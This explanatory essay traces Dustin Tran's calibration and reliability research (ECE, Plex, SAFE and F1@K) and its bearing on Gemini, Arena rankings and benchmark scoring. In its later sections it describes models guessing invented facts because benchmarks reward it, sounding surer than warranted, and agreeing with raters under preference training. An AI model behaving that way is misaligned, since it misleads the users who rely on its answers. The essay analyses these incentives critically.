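The most popular measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

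ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It answers 60 with an average confidence of 95% and gets 48 (80%) right, a gap of 15 points. It answers the other 40 with an average confidence of 65% and gets 28 (70%) right, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

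*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019), which Tran co-wrote, showed that expected calibration error (ECE) can miss severe errors. In the paper's example, a model gives 450 answers with 52% confidence, all wrong, and 550 answers with 58% confidence, all right. Both sets fall into the group between 50% and 60%. Average confidence there is 55.3% and accuracy is 55%, so overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out and the ECE is only 0.3 points.

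ECE also uses only the probability of the model's top answer, although a doctor may care about the second most likely disease too. Because models tend to be very confident, most answers fall into one or two groups, which determine nearly the whole score. More groups give finer detail but leave some with too few answers for a dependable estimate.

The researchers proposed several alternatives. Static calibration error covers the probability of every possible answer. Adaptive calibration error does too, and it sets the group boundaries so each group holds the same number of predictions. General calibration error is a framework for varying these and other choices to see how much each one matters.

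Nixon and colleagues used 32 versions of the measure to rank eight methods for correcting the confidence of an image classifier, and the rankings depended heavily on the version used. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single fitted number, came first on ECE but fourth on the static measure and third on the adaptive one. A method that corrects each class separately came sixth on ECE and first on both alternatives. The adaptive measure also has a weakness, since its groups can become very wide where predictions are sparse.

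*Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021), which lists Tran as its last author, made it easier to compare new methods with earlier ones. Researchers often had to rebuild earlier methods from incomplete descriptions, and a badly tuned copy of an old method makes a new one look better than it is. The paper supplied 83 ready-made experiments covering 19 methods and 9 benchmarks, along with trained models and leaderboards. Tran was therefore involved with leaderboards before Gemini, but these compared models on calibration as well as accuracy.

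### Plex and the three parts of reliability

Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plex*, brought this work together under the term "reliability". They define a reliable model as one that predicts well and also performs consistently across tasks involving uncertainty, new conditions and adaptation. It should do all this without any adjustment for individual tasks. They tested it with ten types of task:

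| Part of reliability | Types of task |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration; passing doubtful cases to a person; spotting inputs that belong to no known class; matching the spread of opinion when human labellers disagree |
| Robust generalisation | New examples similar to the training data; altered inputs, such as drawings instead of photographs; rare subgroups |
| Adaptation | Choosing which examples people should label next; learning from a few examples; judging uncertainty after only a few examples |

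The tasks used 40 datasets, 14 for training and 26 for testing under changed conditions. The images ranged from everyday photographs to retina scans. The language tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, detecting toxic comments, and working out what a user wants from a digital assistant. For the last task, the team assembled a new dataset of more than 50,000 requests.

Plex makes two additions to existing Google models, Vision Transformer for images and T5 for text. The first is an efficient form of ensemble, in which several versions of the model share most of their parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and the system combines their predictions. The second is a new final layer. In the language model, this layer raises uncertainty for inputs far from the training data, and in the image model, it estimates how noisy the labels are for each kind of input. The largest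 image model had 325 million parameters, and the largest language model had nearly a billion. Because computing power was limited, the team added these features to the language model only during fine-tuning.

Plex set new records on many of the 40 datasets. On familiar kinds of images, it roughly halved a calibration error that was already below 2.5%. On unfamiliar images and on language tasks, the improvement was about 3%. When Plex selected the images for people to label, it needed 10% to 38% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy.

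On retina scans like those in training, Plex was 90.0% accurate, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier ensemble. On scans from different equipment and a different group of patients, Plex was more accurate, at 88.8% to 87.6%. But on this second set, as the models set aside more of their least certain cases, every model the team tested eventually became underconfident about correct diagnoses and overconfident about mistakes.

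Larger models and more pretraining data generally improved reliability. Among the image models, how well a model fit its pretraining data had a correlation of 0.98 with its overall reliability score, but only 0.76 with the uncertainty part of that score. Calibration was the main exception, so a more capable model is not necessarily better calibrated. Tran and colleagues suggest this makes sense because calibration is not tied to predictive performance.

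The team also reports that calibration after only a few training examples remained a hard problem, and it tested adaptation only on images. The language tasks required a label or a short code, never a paragraph of prose, which limits any comparison with Gemini.

### Checking long answers

Tran returned to the accuracy of answers while working on Gemini. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which Tran wrote with Jerry Wei and ten others, introduced LongFact, a set of questions that call for long, factual replies, and SAFE, an automatic way to check them. DailyAI reports that GPT-4 wrote the 2,280 questions, which cover 38 topics. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) and *FactAlign* (2024), which describe different parts of the procedure, SAFE works roughly as follows:

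1. A language model splits the response into individual facts.
2. It rewrites vague references, such as replacing "she" with a name, so that each fact makes sense alone.
3. It removes facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It searches Google for evidence on each remaining fact.
5. It reasons about the results and labels the fact "supported" or "not supported".

The number of supported facts is then used to calculate a score called F1@K. Precision is the share of a response's facts that are supported. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by K, the number needed for a complete answer. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that K reflects the length people prefer. F1@K is the harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

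With K set to 100, a response with 40 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and an F1@K score of 0.53. A response with 80 supported facts and 40 unsupported ones scores 0.73, despite having four times as many unsupported claims. When the number of supported facts, S, is below K, the score simplifies to 2S / (K + T), where T is the total number of facts. Adding a claim to the first response therefore raises its expected score if the claim has more than a 27% chance of being supported. F1@K is meant to measure factual accuracy, but it rewards a fair amount of guessing.

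The choice of K is also debatable. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) criticizes a similar score, VeriScore, for using one K for a whole dataset, because a single number is a poor estimate of how many facts a complete answer needs.

SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. It cost about a twentieth as much as the human raters. The researchers concluded that such systems can achieve "superhuman" performance. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, replied that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

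The figures support Marcus's objection. If the sample was typical, the human raters missed the right label on at least a fifth of the facts, which is a low standard for professional fact-checkers. *VERISCORE* (2024) points out that the comparison used only facts from biographies, and that SAFE's relevance check sometimes discards claims it should have tested.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) later tested SAFE against more careful human judgements. Three people with full internet access rated each of 786 facts, also from biographies. SAFE agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time. The paper's own method, BAFE, agreed 89% of the time and used one search per fact, compared with SAFE's five. SAFE is therefore useful for checking text in bulk, but the evidence doesn't show that it outperforms an expert.

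### What Tran has said about the link

On their homepage, Tran names *Uncertainty Baselines* and *Measuring Calibration* as their main evaluation work before Gemini. Tran also worked on evaluation for Gemini, but doesn't say that the Gemini tests used the earlier measures.

The closest published remark predates Gemini. At the end of *Plex*, Tran and colleagues write that their techniques are broadly applicable to other large models, and mention LaMDA and PaLM, two of Google's language models at the time. The remark is about where the methods could work and does not establish that Google used them in a chatbot.

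Some of the same people worked on both. Jeremiah Liu and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, the Gemini app's AutoEval leads, also co-wrote *Plex*. Some ideas in the first Gemini report are also similar to the earlier research. Uncertainty routing treated agreement among a model's answers as a sign of confidence, and the tests with unanswerable requests checked whether the model would admit a problem. The Gemini Team doesn't say who proposed either idea.

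### Votes and reliability tests

Arena votes do not record how confident the models were, so no one can calculate calibration from votes alone. Suppose two models give the same answers to 100 factual questions, and 70 of the answers are right. One model states 95% confidence in every answer and the other states 70%. The first has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 25 points and the second has zero. If voters prefer the more assured tone, the first will rank higher, even with style control.

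Two papers give reasons to expect such a preference. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human annotators often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and that reward models learn this bias. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) write that a persuasive style can make false statements convincing, so users struggle to tell how far to trust a model. Neither finding is based on Arena voters, so the effect on Arena rankings is an inference.

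Post-training can also weaken calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Tran worked on post-training at Google, but results for GPT-4 cannot show whether Gemini's calibration weakened too.

Votes, however, have the important advantage of covering whatever people choose to ask, while *Plex* covered only three kinds of language task. Users can also notice that a letter sounds rude or that an answer missed the point, which a calibration test would not detect. Tran and colleagues criticised benchmarks whose test questions closely resemble the training data, because real use is rarely so predictable.

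Good calibration isn't enough to make a model useful either. A model that answers every yes-or-no question at random, with 50% confidence, will be right about half the time and have an ECE near zero, but people voting on its answers would quickly notice how poor they are.

Reliability tests matter most when someone has to decide whether to act on an answer. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) describes systems that use uncertainty to flag possible errors, decline to answer, or send a question to a person. *Plex* tested the last of these in 2022. A high Arena score helps little with such decisions because it measures a model's average appeal, not the chance that a particular answer is wrong.

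### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Benchmarks with answer keys have a related problem. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models keep inventing facts partly because most tests reward it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

Some of these errors begin in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them from the data. The researchers show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach it to admit ignorance instead, but the usual scoring discourages this. A correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on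 average.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, and the Gemini 2.5 report uses a version of it. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale. An honest "I don't know" may still score below a reasonable answer that contains invented details.

They propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for existing benchmarks. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering, while one with a 95% chance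 would gain half a point.

*Plex* contained a similar objection three years earlier. Tran and colleagues wrote that average accuracy doesn't reflect the consequences of mistakes in real use, and that it can be better for a model to make no prediction or hand the case to an expert. Tran therefore supported the principle behind confidence targets in that paper, but does not appear to have commented on this proposal or publicly applied the principle to Gemini's benchmarks.

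Kalai and colleagues show that models have an incentive to guess, but not how much of their guessing results from it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this explanation alongside two others. One is a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid false statements on every possible input. The other is that post-training rewards what human raters like, including answers that agree with them. If the last explanation is right, training on human preferences would still reward models for sounding surer than they should, even if benchmarks were scored better.
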